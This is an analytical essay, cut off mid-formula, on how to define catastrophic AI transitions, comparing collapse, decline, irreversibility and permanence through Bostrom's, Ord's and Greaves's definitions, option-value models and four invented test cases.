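# Irreversibility and collapse as criteria for catastrophic AI transitions

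## What collapse, decline and irreversibility mean

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could change society for the worse in many ways. For instance, it could help a small group kill millions of people, or it could leave a whole population comfortable but unable to change its government. Writers disagree about which of these changes count as catastrophes. One definition covers only changes that end in the collapse of civilization or that nobody can reverse. It excludes any decline from which people can recover, however severe, so it might not cover a thirty-year depression that halved the world's income. It might cover a quiet loss of self-government if nobody could reverse it.

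A closely related idea is existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or a comparable loss to humanity's whole future. The exact definition is disputed. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, cites definitions by the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord that include both extinction and a permanent or unrecoverable loss of humanity's potential.

A transition is a society's change from one lasting arrangement to another, and an AI transition is one in which AI is a main cause. A government that rules by emergency decree for six months and then steps down has not brought about a transition, because the new arrangement did not last. Kasirzadeh uses "catastrophic transition" in a narrower sense from systems analysis, to mean an abrupt change of state when stress on a system passes a critical threshold, as when a glass shatters under rising pressure. The wider sense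 also includes changes so gradual that nobody could name the year they happened. AI can be a main cause without acting on its own. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, list harmful human use, organizational failure and competitive deployment alongside AI systems that pursue the wrong goals.

### Four questions in one word

Someone who calls a change catastrophic may mean that people lose a great deal, that they lose it fast, that nobody could undo the loss, or that nobody ever does. If nobody could undo a loss, nobody will, but none of the other claims strictly implies another. For example, the collapse of the Egyptian Old Kingdom was a large, fast loss that people later undid. Tainter (1988), in *The Collapse of Complex Societies*, describes how the kingdom broke up in 2181 BC into a period of looting, famine and strife between districts. A new dynasty began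 to restore order in 2131 BC, though local rulers kept some of their independence until about 1870 BC.

In discussing AI, Sienicki and Sienicki put most weight on the difference between the damage a disaster does and the prospects for repair. They argue that two disasters with comparable losses can lead to very different futures if one preserves knowledge and the ability to coordinate and the other permanently removes them. A count of deaths and ruined infrastructure in the first year would look the same for both. They also distinguish how long a collapse lasts from whether people can recover from it, since a society may stay far below its old level for centuries and still be able to recover.

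### Collapse and decline

The standard definition of collapse comes from archaeology. Tainter says a society has collapsed when it shows "a rapid, significant loss of an established level of sociopolitical complexity." Complexity here includes social ranks, specialized occupations, central control, trade, the flow of information, and the size of the territory one political unit governs. *Theories and Models* (Roman 2023), a survey of explanations for societal collapse, still uses nearly the same words to define it.

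In Tainter's definition of collapse, "established" means that the society had been at its level of complexity, or developing toward it, for more than one or two generations. He therefore treats the end of the Carolingian Empire as a failed attempt at empire building rather than a collapse. "Rapid" means within a few decades at most, and "significant" means a substantial loss of political and social structure. He classes slower or milder losses as "weakness and decline".

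This definition is relative to the size of the society, so a band of foragers who largely give up sharing when their environment deteriorates counts as having collapsed, just as Rome does. It is also political and does not depend on how many people die. After invaders sacked the capital of the Western Chou in 771 BC, China stayed divided until 221 BC, yet Confucius wrote in those centuries and several schools of philosophy flourished. Collapses usually bring great suffering, but the definition does not require it.

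A slightly broader wording is more useful for AI. Collapse is a rapid and large loss of the organization, technology and institutions that a society depends on. Decline is a loss of capacity, welfare or institutional strength, at any speed, that does not break the basic organization of society. Unlike Tainter's usage, this definition allows decline to be both fast and severe. For example, a society would be in decline if incomes fell by half in five years but courts, governments and power grids kept working.

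Collapse also comes in sizes. Steel, DesRoches and Mintz-Woo (2022), in *Climate change and the threat to civilization*, define it by function, as the loss of a society's capacity to maintain security, the rule of law and the supply of necessities such as food and water. They wrote about climate change, but nothing in the definition depends on the climate. They distinguish three scenarios:

- In a local collapse, particular vulnerable places fail while civilization elsewhere largely adapts.
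- In the "broken world", a label they take from the philosopher Tim Mulgan, cities and sometimes whole states have failed in many regions. Some large cities and national governments survive, but they function badly.
- In a global collapse, people have virtually abandoned all large urban areas, no working nation state remains, and the world's population has fallen significantly.

The Syrian civil war may be an example of a local collapse. Model simulations indicate that climate change more than doubled the likelihood of the kind of drought implicated in the war, but existing political conflict and incompetent government may also have been crucial. Historical collapses seem usually to have had several causes, so it is safer to say that AI might be "a main cause" of a collapse than "the cause".

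Steel and colleagues disagree with Tainter that a collapse must be fast. They think a global collapse might start small and play out over a century or more. Sienicki and Sienicki's definition of civilizational collapse for the case of AI doesn't require speed either. It requires a "large and persistent decline" in the capacities that sustain global civilization, but sets no numerical threshold.

Specifying what is collapsing resolves much of this disagreement. In the scenario of Steel and colleagues, failures spread from place to place, and further shocks bring down the weakened survivors. Each city or state could collapse within Tainter's few decades while the world as a whole takes a century. A society that loses everything so evenly that no stage of the loss is rapid still fits neither "collapse" nor "decline" comfortably. That is a real drawback of keeping speed in the definition, but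 probably an acceptable one. If any sufficiently bad decline were a collapse, nobody could ask whether a severe decline without a collapse should count as catastrophic, which is one of the main points in dispute.

### Irreversible and permanent

Irreversibility is harder to define than collapse. The legal scholar Sunstein (2010) points out in *Irreversibility* that any loss is in a sense irreversible because time flows in one direction. A definition is useless if it counts every change as irreversible for this reason, or if it counts none because someone with unlimited time and resources could in principle reverse any of them.

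In *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2024) reviewed 91 scientific articles that make substantive use of these terms, and about three quarters gave no definition. The review found two senses in use. In the categorical sense, a change cannot be reversed on any timescale, as with the extinction of a species. In the relative sense, a change is irreversible on some timescale that people care about but might reverse itself on a longer one. Whether a change counts as irreversible can therefore depend on the timescale chosen. Two influential studies of climate tipping points distinguish a "political time horizon" of less than a hundred years from an "ethical time horizon" of 1,000 or 10,000 years.

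Pols and Romijn (2013), in *Irreversible Social Change*, argue that one must also ask for whom a change is irreversible. On their definition a change is irreversible for a given party if three things hold:

- The party can expect the effects to last for its lifetime or longer.
- It lacks the means to undo them and cannot acquire those means.
- The change destroys something for which the party has reason to think there is no substitute, or creates something with no functional equivalent.

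A new law can be irreversible for a citizen who has no power to repeal it, even though the government that passed it can reverse it. When the government of Tanzania leases land to a foreign investor for 99 years, the smallholders who farmed it will not live to see it returned, though the country will eventually get it back. When a language dies with its last speaker, all of humanity together could not bring it back. Pols and Romijn call such changes universally irreversible.

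In discussions of catastrophe, an irreversible change is usually one after which humanity, or a whole society over many generations, has no realistic way back. "Realistic" depends on a judgement about how much effort and hardship people could be expected to bear, so the term is not purely descriptive. The definition also doesn't specify how much must be restored. Sienicki and Sienicki count it as recovery if societies regain the capacities that a viable human future needs, even if they don't recreate today's institutions or technologies. An unrecoverable collapse is therefore one after which people survive but can never rebuild a comparable civilization.

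A permanent change is one that lasts for the rest of humanity's future, whether or not anyone could have undone it. On the scale of a single lifetime, a girl who gives up the piano at fifteen, keeps the instrument and never plays again has quit permanently but not irreversibly, because she could have started again in any later year. If an injury had cost her the use of her hands, the change would have been both. Similarly, a parliament's decision to let an automated system set welfare payments would be permanent but not irreversible if the parliament kept every legal and practical means of taking the power back but never used them.

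How long a loss lasts is therefore weak evidence about whether anyone could reverse it. Sienicki and Sienicki make the related point that a society's failure to recover by a particular date does not prove that its collapse is permanent, and that a low estimated chance of recovery does not make the collapse irreversible. Anyone who claims that a collapse is permanent or irreversible has to explain what would keep preventing recovery.

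### Four test cases

Four invented cases help to show where the different standards for catastrophe disagree.

**Case A.** An AI-enabled attack kills 10 million people. Hospitals, power and transport fail across several countries but are all running again within five years.

**Case B.** Over a few years the world's population falls by 90 percent and industry stops. The survivors' descendants take 500 years to recover.

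**Case C.** People live well. They are healthy, safe and prosperous, and they can never again change who or what governs them.

**Case D.** Courts, elections, public administration and the press weaken over fifty years, without a sudden break, as AI takes over more of their work. People could repair the damage at any time, but doing so keeps getting harder.

| Case | What do people lose? | How fast? | Could anyone undo it? | Does anyone undo it? |
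| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 million lives; services for a time | At once | The loss of services, yes; the deaths, no | Services return within five years |
| B | Nine tenths of the population; industry | A few years | Yes, over many generations | Yes, after 500 years |
| C | The power to change who or what governs them | At any speed | No | Never |
| D | Institutional strength | Over fifty years | Yes, at a rising cost | The case leaves this open |

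Every death in case A is irreversible in the strictest sense. If the attack still counts as recoverable, this is because the criterion applies to the arrangement of society, which survives intact, rather than to each loss within it. Case A is also not a transition in the sense given above. One dispute between the rival positions is whether a standard that sets aside 10 million deaths in this way can be right.

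Case B is a global collapse on Steel and colleagues' scale. Greece provides a rough regional precedent. After the destruction of the Mycenaean palaces began around 1200 BC, the number of occupied settlements there fell from 320 in the thirteenth century BC to 40 in the eleventh. Tainter reports estimates that the population fell by 75 to 90 percent. Recovery in case B takes a little less than the 550 years China took to reunify. This is longer than the political horizon from the climate literature but shorter than the ethical one, so the change is irreversible by the political horizon only. It is also irreversible in Pols and Romijn's sense for everyone alive when it happens.

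Case C involves no deaths and none of the usual signs of collapse. Central control and the flow of information, two of Tainter's marks of complexity, might even increase. But people have lost their influence over their own future, which is called permanent disempowerment when the loss lasts for good. Sienicki and Sienicki list it as an extreme outcome separate from extinction and irreversible collapse, and note that it can coexist with material prosperity. They also stress that handing decisions to machines does not produce it unless people have lost every realistic means of taking those decisions back.

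Case D is decline in the plainest sense, because it is slow, continuous and reversible throughout. It could still turn out to be permanent if people in each decade judged the repair too expensive and put it off. The rising cost also makes it unclear how long repair remains "realistic". A repair that takes one year's public revenue is clearly realistic and one that takes thirty years' revenue may not be, but the description of the case sets no cutoff between them.

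## The case for making irreversible loss the dividing line

### Bostrom's and Ord's definitions

Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) sorted dangers by how many people they threaten and by whether those people could recover. He called a risk "endurable" if its victims can recover from the damage or find ways of coping with it, and "terminal" if it kills them or cripples them for good. For a single person, the theft of a car is endurable and a life sentence in prison is terminal. An existential risk is a terminal risk for humanity as a whole, one that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential." Bostrom classed a world war fought with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style Reich that lasted ten years as endurable, because humanity could eventually recover from either.

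Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, kept this idea and divided existential catastrophes into four classes. The classes depend on "technological maturity", a level of productive power and control over nature close to the feasible maximum.

- In human extinction, humanity dies out before it reaches technological maturity.
- In permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never gets there. It might collapse and never recover, collapse and recover in an endless cycle, or simply stop making progress.
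- In flawed realization, humanity gets there in a way that yields only a small part of the possible value and that nobody can feasibly put right. For example, machines without consciousness might replace people, leaving a rich world with nobody in it to enjoy the wealth.
- In subsequent ruination, humanity reaches maturity in good shape and later ruins its prospects for good.

A plateau in progress is on this list, even though nobody loses anything they already had, because Bostrom measures the loss against what humanity could have become. Whether the loss is sudden or slow doesn't matter to him.

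In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) lists three kinds of existential catastrophe instead of four. Extinction leaves a world without humans, and unrecoverable collapse leaves a world without civilization. In an unrecoverable dystopia, civilization survives but is "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value." His general definition, which Convergence Analysis quotes in *Are existential risks just about humanity*, is "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential." Greaves (2023) suggests in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that "potential", when made precise, amounts to expected value. In an interview with Andy Fitch, Ord gave two examples that stop short of extinction. A catastrophe might damage the environment so badly that people remain foragers forever, or a totalitarian regime might take over the world and keep everyone in extremely constrained lives.

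Bostrom writes of "unrecovered" collapse, which is permanent, whereas Ord writes of "unrecoverable" collapse, which is irreversible. The difference doesn't matter for extinction, but it matters a good deal for case D.

Bostrom and Ord both define *existential* catastrophe, but they also use the word "catastrophe" for lesser events. Bostrom applies it to the world wars, and Ord to severe climate change that humanity survives. The claim that only an irreversible loss makes an AI transition catastrophic therefore goes further than either definition. Three arguments support that claim, or at least treating irreversible losses as a separate class.

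### The size of the lost future

The best-known argument comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, whom Bostrom quotes at length. In 1984 Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He believed that the difference between the two wars was "very much greater" than the difference between peace and the first war, though he thought most people would disagree. They would be right if only deaths counted, since in a world of eight billion people the first war kills 7.92 billion and the second kills only 80 million more. Parfit's reason was that the second war would also cut off a history that has barely begun. Civilization is a few thousand years old, and the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years.

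Bostrom calculates that Earth could support ten quadrillion (10¹⁶) future lives if a billion people at a time lived on it for a billion years, each for about a century. That is more than a million lives for every person alive today. Reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth 100 million lives in expectation. His estimates that include people settling other parts of the universe are much higher. He derives from this reasoning a rule of thumb called maxipok, which is to maximize the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe.

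The same reasoning puts a recoverable disaster on the other side of the line, because a setback delays the future but takes little away from it. According to *The precipice*, humanity loses about one part in five billion of its potential with each year of delay, as distant galaxies move out of reach. At that rate, the 500 years lost in case B would amount to one ten-millionth of the total. This calculation leaves out the suffering of everyone who lives through the collapse. A defender of the argument can acknowledge that suffering and still say that the whole of the future would be a vastly larger loss.

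Parfit's comparison works only if the survivors rebuild. If the remaining 80 million people and their descendants could never restore a comparable civilization, the 99 percent war would also destroy most of humanity's future, and would be much closer to extinction than to peace. Whether people would rebuild after a collapse caused by AI is a factual question. Whatever the answer, the dividing line in this argument is whether civilization recovers, not how many people die.

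To count as catastrophic, a loss must be both irreversible and very large. When a dialect dies out, the loss is irreversible, but almost all of humanity's future remains intact. Bostrom comes closest to saying how large the loss must be with the word "drastically".

### Learning from mistakes

Another argument should appeal even to someone who gives no weight to distant generations. People have learned to handle most dangers by suffering from them. Bostrom mentions poisonous foods, car accidents, epidemics, and the disasters at Chernobyl and Bhopal. After such events, survivors could work out what had gone wrong and change their habits and laws. An existential catastrophe leaves nobody in a position to do this, so he calls the usual approach of seeing what happens, limiting the damage and learning from it "unworkable".

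In his interview with Fitch, Ord says that people normally get evidence and political will from failures. To measure a one percent chance of disaster, scientists might want a thousand trials with about ten failures, but nobody can run a thousand trials of something that might end civilization. Failures also create political will, because people who have seen how bad things can get want to change them. A government facing an existential risk has to act without that political will or evidence from past failures, relying instead on indirect evidence and inference.

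Before the first test of an atomic bomb, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists had to rely on calculation, because testing the possibility by experiment would have meant risking that outcome. We now know that the bomb could not have ignited the atmosphere, but Bostrom still counts the test as the first man-made existential risk, because people have to decide on the knowledge they have at the time.

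This argument fits extinction better than it fits the other outcomes. People living under a permanent dystopia might understand how they got there and lack only the power to use the lesson. The argument also covers only the final failure. If a dangerous technology tends to cause ten recoverable accidents before an irreversible one, trial and error still works for a while. How well it works depends on how closely the recoverable accidents resemble the irreversible one. Ord also sees a danger that institutions that believe they must never fail even once may overreach, and so diminish humanity's potential in a different way without anyone noticing.

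### Keeping options open

The third argument began in economics, with the question of whether to develop wild land. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, studied irreversible decisions whose benefits are still uncertain. For instance, a valley left wild can still be turned into a reservoir later, but flooding it destroys the original valley permanently. They showed that if better information is coming, even a decision-maker with no aversion to risk should be more reluctant to take the irreversible step, because waiting preserves the valuable option of acting on that information.

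Suppose a new technology has a 0.2 probability of being harmful. In each of two periods, it produces a benefit of 10 if it is safe and a loss of 30 if it is harmful. Everyone learns which it is at the end of the first period. The expected value in any single period is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2, so the technology looks worth deploying.

If people can withdraw the technology, deploying it now brings an average of 2 in the first period. In the second period they keep it if it is safe and drop it if it is harmful, which brings 0.8 × 10 = 8, for a total of 10. Waiting brings nothing in the first period and 8 in the second, so deploying now is better.

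If nobody can withdraw the technology, deploying it now brings 2 in the first period and only 2 in the second, because people are stuck with it even if it turns out to be harmful. The total falls from 10 to 4, and waiting is now better because it is still worth 8. The benefits and the odds of harm are the same as before. The drop of 6 is the 0.2 chance of harm multiplied by the second-period loss of 30 that people could otherwise have avoided.

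All this assumes that people will learn the truth whether or not anyone deploys. If only deployment reveals it, people who wait know no more in the second period than they did at the start. The best they can do then is deploy, for an average of 2. Deploying now is worth 4 even if nobody can undo it, so it is better than waiting.

| Can people undo deployment? | How do they learn the truth? | Value of deploying now | Value of waiting |
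| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | It comes out anyway | 10 | 8 |
| No | It comes out anyway | 4 | 8 |
| Yes | Only by deploying | 10 | 2 |
| No | Only by deploying | 4 | 2 |

People may also be able to start small by deploying the technology in a tenth of the economy. Suppose they can't undo this trial, but it reveals how full deployment would turn out. The trial yields 0.2 in the first period. In the second, there is an 80 percent chance of full deployment worth 10, and a 20 percent chance of a loss of 3 from the tenth that can't be undone. The total is 0.2 + 8 − 0.6 = 7.6, which is nearly as good as waiting for free information and much better than deploying everywhere at once.

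Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply similar reasoning to a whole economy. Each sector can keep an old technology or adopt a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have harmful uses, which they call a disaster, and a sector that is using it at that moment may be unable to switch back. They give the example of language models in secondary schools, which it may be impossible to remove even after it becomes clear that they harm learning. In their model a sector should adopt the new technology when

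αN − O > μλη × [O/(ρ − h) − (α − δ)N/(ρ − g)]

The left side is the immediate gain in output. N and O are the current quality of the new and old technologies, and α measures how well the new one suits the sector. On the right side, μ is the current probability that a disaster will ever happen, λ is the rate at which it would arrive if so, and η is the probability of getting stuck with the new technology. The bracket gives the loss from being stuck by comparing the long-run value of returning to the old technology with that of continuing with the new one and its damage δ. Here ρ is the discount rate, and h and g are the growth rates of the old and new technologies.

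If η were zero, the right side would also be zero, and every sector should switch as soon as the new technology was more productive. So all the caution in the model comes from irreversibility, since Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society is risk-neutral.

As time passes without a disaster, μ falls, so under reasonable conditions the best policy is to adopt slowly at first and faster later. When the possible damage is large, a technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly, at least after an initial period. Its potential for damage grows along with its capabilities, and a short delay sacrifices little when most of the benefits are far in the future. Private firms will tend to adopt too fast because they bear only part of the damage. Taxes tailored to each sector could correct this. If those aren't feasible, it may help to ban the technology in the most dangerous sectors until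 the risk has fallen.

These results belong to the second row of the table. Acemoglu and Lensman assume, mostly for simplicity, that society learns about a disaster at a rate that doesn't depend on how many sectors have adopted the technology. This may be wrong for AI. Laboratory tests can reveal some dangers, but the effects on elections or schools may not appear until many people use the systems. Gans (2024) emphasizes that it is uncertain whether AI's potential harms will occur and whether regulating AI alone would mitigate them. That uncertainty is a reason to wait if evidence will accumulate without deployment, but a reason to deploy, preferably in small trials, if it won't.

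Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, models a choice between two technological paths. He finds that in many scenarios rules that apply after the fact, particularly liability for harm, do better than restrictions in advance. But liability works only if courts still exist and money can make up for the harm, and neither might be true after an irreversible catastrophe.

Bostrom extends the argument from uncertain facts to uncertain values, so that it covers outcomes in which nobody dies. He imagines a perfectly reliable genie that offers humanity any future it wants. Even if everyone agreed on a wish, the future that looked best at the time might turn out to be dismal. If people are this unsure what is worth having, they should preserve their ability to find out and to change course.

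Option value alone, though, gives a sliding scale rather than a dividing line. If the chance of getting stuck in the two-period example is η, deploying now is worth 10 − 6η, which falls below the value of waiting once η exceeds one third. There is no jump at η = 1, where getting stuck is certain. Drawing a dividing line also requires counting the size of the lost future, which makes the loss from getting stuck enormous for one class of outcomes and modest for the rest.

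### Disagreement about future people

The case depends heavily on those ten quadrillion future lives, and philosophers disagree about whether it is a loss if they never begin. Bostrom explicitly assumes that a life has the same value whether the person already exists or will exist only because of what people do now. Many who hold a "person-affecting" view, which focuses on how outcomes affect particular people, reject this. If only the people alive at the time matter, the gap between peace and Parfit's 99 percent war is greater than the gap between that war and extinction. Greaves notes two other grounds for doubting that human extinction would be enormously bad. Some people think reducing suffering matters far more than adding happiness, and some think the harm humans do to other animals outweighs the good in human lives.

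Bostrom replies that other moral outlooks also give grounds for condemning existential catastrophe. He cites the philosopher Robert Adams, who sees the future of humanity as a vast shared project to which people owe some loyalty. People might also have a duty to pass on what earlier generations left them. These are good reasons to avoid an irreversible loss, but unlike a ratio of a million future lives to each present one, they don't show how much worse such a loss is than a recoverable disaster. Bostrom accepts that the answer may vary substantially between moral theories.

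Separating extinction from the other outcomes helps more. If a totalitarian regime takes permanent control of the world, billions of people will live under it, and one can find that terrible without thinking that anybody ought to create happy people. Greaves expects that even those who doubt that extinction is bad will want to count such a takeover as an existential catastrophe. The arguments about trial and error and about option value don't depend on the ten quadrillion either. The two-period example would work just as well if nobody were ever born again. The objection therefore leaves much of the case intact, but it weakens the claim that the gap between irreversible and recoverable losses is far larger than every other difference.

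### The irreversible costs of delay

In the two-period example, waiting forfeits only one period's benefits, but in practice it can cause permanent losses. Sunstein argues that when regulators don't know how likely an irreversible harm is, they should be willing to pay for the option of preventing it later. He also points out that precautions can be irreversible, since money spent on cutting emissions can't be recovered if the cuts prove unnecessary. A rule against all irreversible steps could therefore forbid both action and inaction.

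Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes a much stronger version of this point about AI that far exceeds human abilities. About 170,000 people die every day, and such AI might cure disease and ageing. He assumes that people alive today have an average of 40 years left without it and 1,400 years with it, which is roughly how long they would live if everyone faced the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If launching it now has a probability x of killing everyone at once, launching still raises life expectancy as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for x up to about 97 percent.

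That is a choice between deploying now and never deploying. If safety research lowers the risk over time, waiting can be worthwhile, but usually not for long. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, Bostrom's formula gives a best delay of about eight months for an initial risk of 20 percent and a little over nine years for an initial risk of 50 percent. He tentatively advises moving quickly towards the capability and then being ready to pause briefly before full deployment.

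Defenders of the dividing line can answer that this calculation counts only people alive now and so leaves out the loss of all future generations. Bostrom says that, from a standpoint that includes possible future people, even very long delays can in theory be best if they lower existential risk. In a preface to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he warns that a full answer would have to consider such other factors. The objection about delay therefore depends on the same premise as the objection about future people, since someone who cares only about people alive today has reason both to reject the line and to hurry.

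A harder problem is that delay can be irreversible by the defenders' own standard. Bostrom worries that the apparatus needed to enforce a pause could push the world towards totalitarianism, or that a brief moratorium could become a permanent ban. Humanity might then never reach technological maturity, an outcome he classified in 2013 as permanent stagnation. This could happen without anyone intending it. At any given time, the people in charge might be healthy enough to gain from waiting a few more decades, and their successors might have their own reasons for delay. If every generation could have lifted the ban, though, it would be permanent but not strictly irreversible.

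The irreversibility criterion identifies which losses from deploying or waiting deserve the most weight, but it can't settle by itself which to choose. A pause will often be easier to undo than a deployment, although this depends on the pause. That is a fair reason to lean towards caution.

### Making recoverable disasters look minor

Bostrom wrote in 2002 that, for humankind as a whole, even the worst wars and epidemics so far are "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life." People understandably object to a way of thinking that leads to statements like this.

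Bostrom addresses the worry in the same paper, where he says that calling a risk endurable doesn't make it acceptable, and that a short-lived Reich could be terminal for the groups it persecuted. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, argues that those who commit genocide seek to remake the human condition permanently by removing some ways of being human, so genocide fits Bostrom's own definition and he should have built it into his theory. This criticism is partly unfair, since he names genocide as a local terminal risk. But a loss doesn't become reversible because it falls on only part of humanity. Genocide stays below the line because of the number of people it affects, so the line depends on scope as well as irreversibility.

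The objection also matters in practice. If we accept the figure of ten quadrillion lives, a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction is worth more than saving a billion people for certain, as Bostrom himself points out. He adds that maxipok is only a rule of thumb and that there are other moral ends, which weakens the conclusion but doesn't remove it.

Defenders of the line could reply that recoverable disasters matter a great deal because they make irreversible ones more likely. Ord told Fitch that ruling out war between great powers would remove perhaps a tenth of the existential risk over the next century. An AI-enabled attack that killed 10 million people might start such a war, so defenders have a strong reason to prevent it. It is an odd reason, though, since the 10 million deaths would then matter mainly because of what might follow them.

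It is probably better to keep the dividing line but stop reserving the word "catastrophe" for irreversible losses. The arguments for the line show that these losses need separate treatment, often much more caution, and possibly far more weight, but not that a disaster must be irreversible to count as a catastrophe.

### Verdicts on the four test cases

If we reserve "catastrophic" for irreversible losses, case A does not qualify. The attack kills 10 million people, but humanity as a whole survives and has its hospitals and power back within five years.

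Case B isn't catastrophic either, although nine tenths of humanity die and recovery takes 500 years. This is the most uncomfortable verdict, and it follows directly from Parfit's reasoning. It can also be reached only in hindsight, because somebody living in the second century of the collapse couldn't know that recovery would come and would be right to consider irreversible loss a serious possibility.

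In case C nobody can undo the change, so whether it counts as catastrophic depends on how much people have lost. Ord's dystopia has little or no value, and Bostrom's flawed realization yields only a small part of what was possible. The people in case C are healthy, safe and prosperous. If the rulers they can't replace happen to govern well forever, it isn't clear that either definition applies. Case C is more clearly catastrophic under the argument from option value, because these people can never correct a mistake about how they should live, however comfortable they are.

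Case D is not catastrophic as long as people could realistically repair their institutions. If the repair becomes too difficult, the case becomes catastrophic at that point, though nobody may notice. People might instead always be able to repair their institutions but never do it. Bostrom's definition would then cover the case if the weakness kept humanity from ever reaching technological maturity. Ord's definition would not, because the damage was never unrecoverable.

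## The case for treating irreversibility as a matter of degree

Bostrom's and Ord's definitions depend heavily on whether a loss is permanent or beyond recovery, but when the loss happens, people can usually only estimate the odds of recovery. They might think a new dictatorship has one chance in a hundred of ever falling, or four chances in ten. *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) proposes a definition that takes such odds into account.

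One argument for treating irreversibility as a matter of degree compares two imagined regimes. In the first, a totalitarian government takes over the Earth and uses mass surveillance to prevent any rebellion, so nobody has a chance of escape. After thousands of years, a supervolcano ruins farming for decades and everyone dies. The eruption ends human history, but the takeover had already done most of the damage. Bostrom's definition handles this case well, because humanity's potential was permanently lost at the takeover.

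In the second example, humanity has a slight chance of escaping. This takeover still seems to be an existential catastrophe, since people have almost as much reason to prevent it as the first. But if humanity does escape and recover, it would be odd to say that its potential was permanently lost. Cotton-Barratt and Ord conclude that "potential isn't binary", and define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. Expected value is the average value of all possible futures, weighted by their probabilities.

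### What is still possible and what is still likely

Greaves equates "potential" with expected value because two other readings of the word fail. One of them is the value of the best future still possible. She tests it on a case called "Dictatorship with narrow escape hatch", in which a global dictatorship has about a 1 percent chance of being overthrown and otherwise lasts until humans die out.

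An example with invented numbers illustrates the problem. Suppose humanity's future is worth 100 before the takeover and 100 again if people escape, while a lasting dictatorship is worth 2 and extinction 0. If humanity's potential is the value of the best future still possible, it stays at 100 as long as there is any chance of escape. Potential therefore doesn't change when that chance falls from 100 percent to 1 percent, but it drops to 2 when the last 1 percent disappears.

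The problem gets worse if we take "possible" literally. As Greaves points out, a quantum fluctuation could in principle restore an extinct humanity down to the last atom, so even extinction wouldn't reduce potential in this sense. We could restrict the definition to realistic possibilities, but then we have to decide how probable a future must be to count as realistic. The usual description of an irreversible change as one with no realistic way back has the same problem, because it doesn't specify whether a 1 percent chance of escape is realistic.

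Potential could also mean the value we would expect if humanity acted as well as it could. Greaves rejects this too, since many of the outcomes people worry about are catastrophes because nobody expects humanity to act that well.

### Greaves's condition

Greaves counts an event as an existential catastrophe if it removes more than a certain fraction, α, of the expected value that immediate and painless extinction would remove. In symbols, an event C qualifies if

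E[V, p] − E[V, p_C] > α × (E[V, p] − E[V, p_X])

V is the value of the future, and p is the probabilities that the evidence supports before the event. E[V, p] is the expected value of the future under those probabilities. p_C is what p becomes if we suppose that C happens, and p_X is what it becomes if we suppose that humanity goes extinct instantly and painlessly. The left side is therefore the loss from the event, and the bracket on the right is the loss from extinction.

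Extinction serves as a benchmark because a "large fraction" of value has no meaning until we say what it is a fraction of. If we added 50 to every value in the example, the differences on both sides would stay the same. The benchmark assumes that extinction would be very bad. If humanity's expected future were worth no more than extinction, the right side would be zero and the slightest loss would count as an existential catastrophe. Greaves accepts that people who doubt that extinction is bad would need a different benchmark.

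With a 1 percent chance of escape, the expected value after the takeover is 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 2 = 2.98, so the loss is about 97. With a 40 percent chance, the expected value is 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 2 = 41.2, so the loss is 58.8. Extinction would cause a loss of 100, so the event counts at α = 0.9 if the loss is above 90 and at α = 0.5 if it is above 50.

| Chance of escape | Expected value after the takeover | Loss | Counts at α = 0.5? | Counts at α = 0.9? |
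| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2 | 98 | Yes | Yes |
| 1% | 2.98 | 97.02 | Yes | Yes |
| 10% | 11.8 | 88.2 | Yes | No |
| 40% | 41.2 | 58.8 | Yes | No |
| 60% | 60.8 | 39.2 | No | No |

The top row is the strictly irreversible case, and it is hardly different from the row below it. This is the main argument for treating irreversibility as a matter of degree. If we care about irreversible losses because they are so large, we should care almost as much about losses that are very probably irreversible.

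The same arithmetic applies to later events. If the regime eventually falls, Cotton-Barratt and Ord call the escape an "existential eucatastrophe", an event that leaves expected value much higher than before. If the chance of escape disappears instead, they count that as a second existential catastrophe, because humanity loses most of the expected value it had left. Whether the loss is that large depends on how likely escape was. Losing a 1 percent chance of escape reduces expected value from 2.98 to 2, a loss of about a third, while losing a 40 percent chance reduces it from 41.2 to 2, a loss of about 95 percent. At α = 0.9, a takeover that leaves a 40 percent chance of escape isn't an existential catastrophe, but the later loss of that chance is.

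### How large a fraction?

Greaves calls the choice of α "somewhat vague or arbitrary". She suggests 90 percent but says 50 percent would also be reasonable. She doesn't regard the vagueness as a defect, since the concept of existential catastrophe is vague in the same way.

In the example, a takeover counts as an existential catastrophe at α = 0.9 if the chance of escape is below about 8 percent, and at α = 0.5 if it is below about 49 percent. When the chance falls between those figures, two people who agree on every fact and every value could still disagree about whether the takeover qualifies if they set α differently. No further evidence would settle that disagreement, so stating the odds of recovery and the size of the loss is more informative than arguing about the label.

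Decisions also should not depend on whether an event falls in the category. Raising the chance of escape from 7 to 9 percent adds 1.96 to expected value, and so does raising it from 27 to 29 percent. Both improvements are therefore worth the same effort, even though at α = 0.9 only the first takes the event out of the category.

*Beyond Existential Risk* goes further and argues against giving priority to any such category. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) describes a choice about whether to form a strong world government. Doing so would cut this century's risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1 percent to zero, but would lock in more authoritarian control and make civilization 5 percent less valuable at all future times. Its formula for the value of an action x, compared with a baseline b of doing nothing useful, is

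(P_x − P_b) × K_b + P_x × (K_x − K_b)

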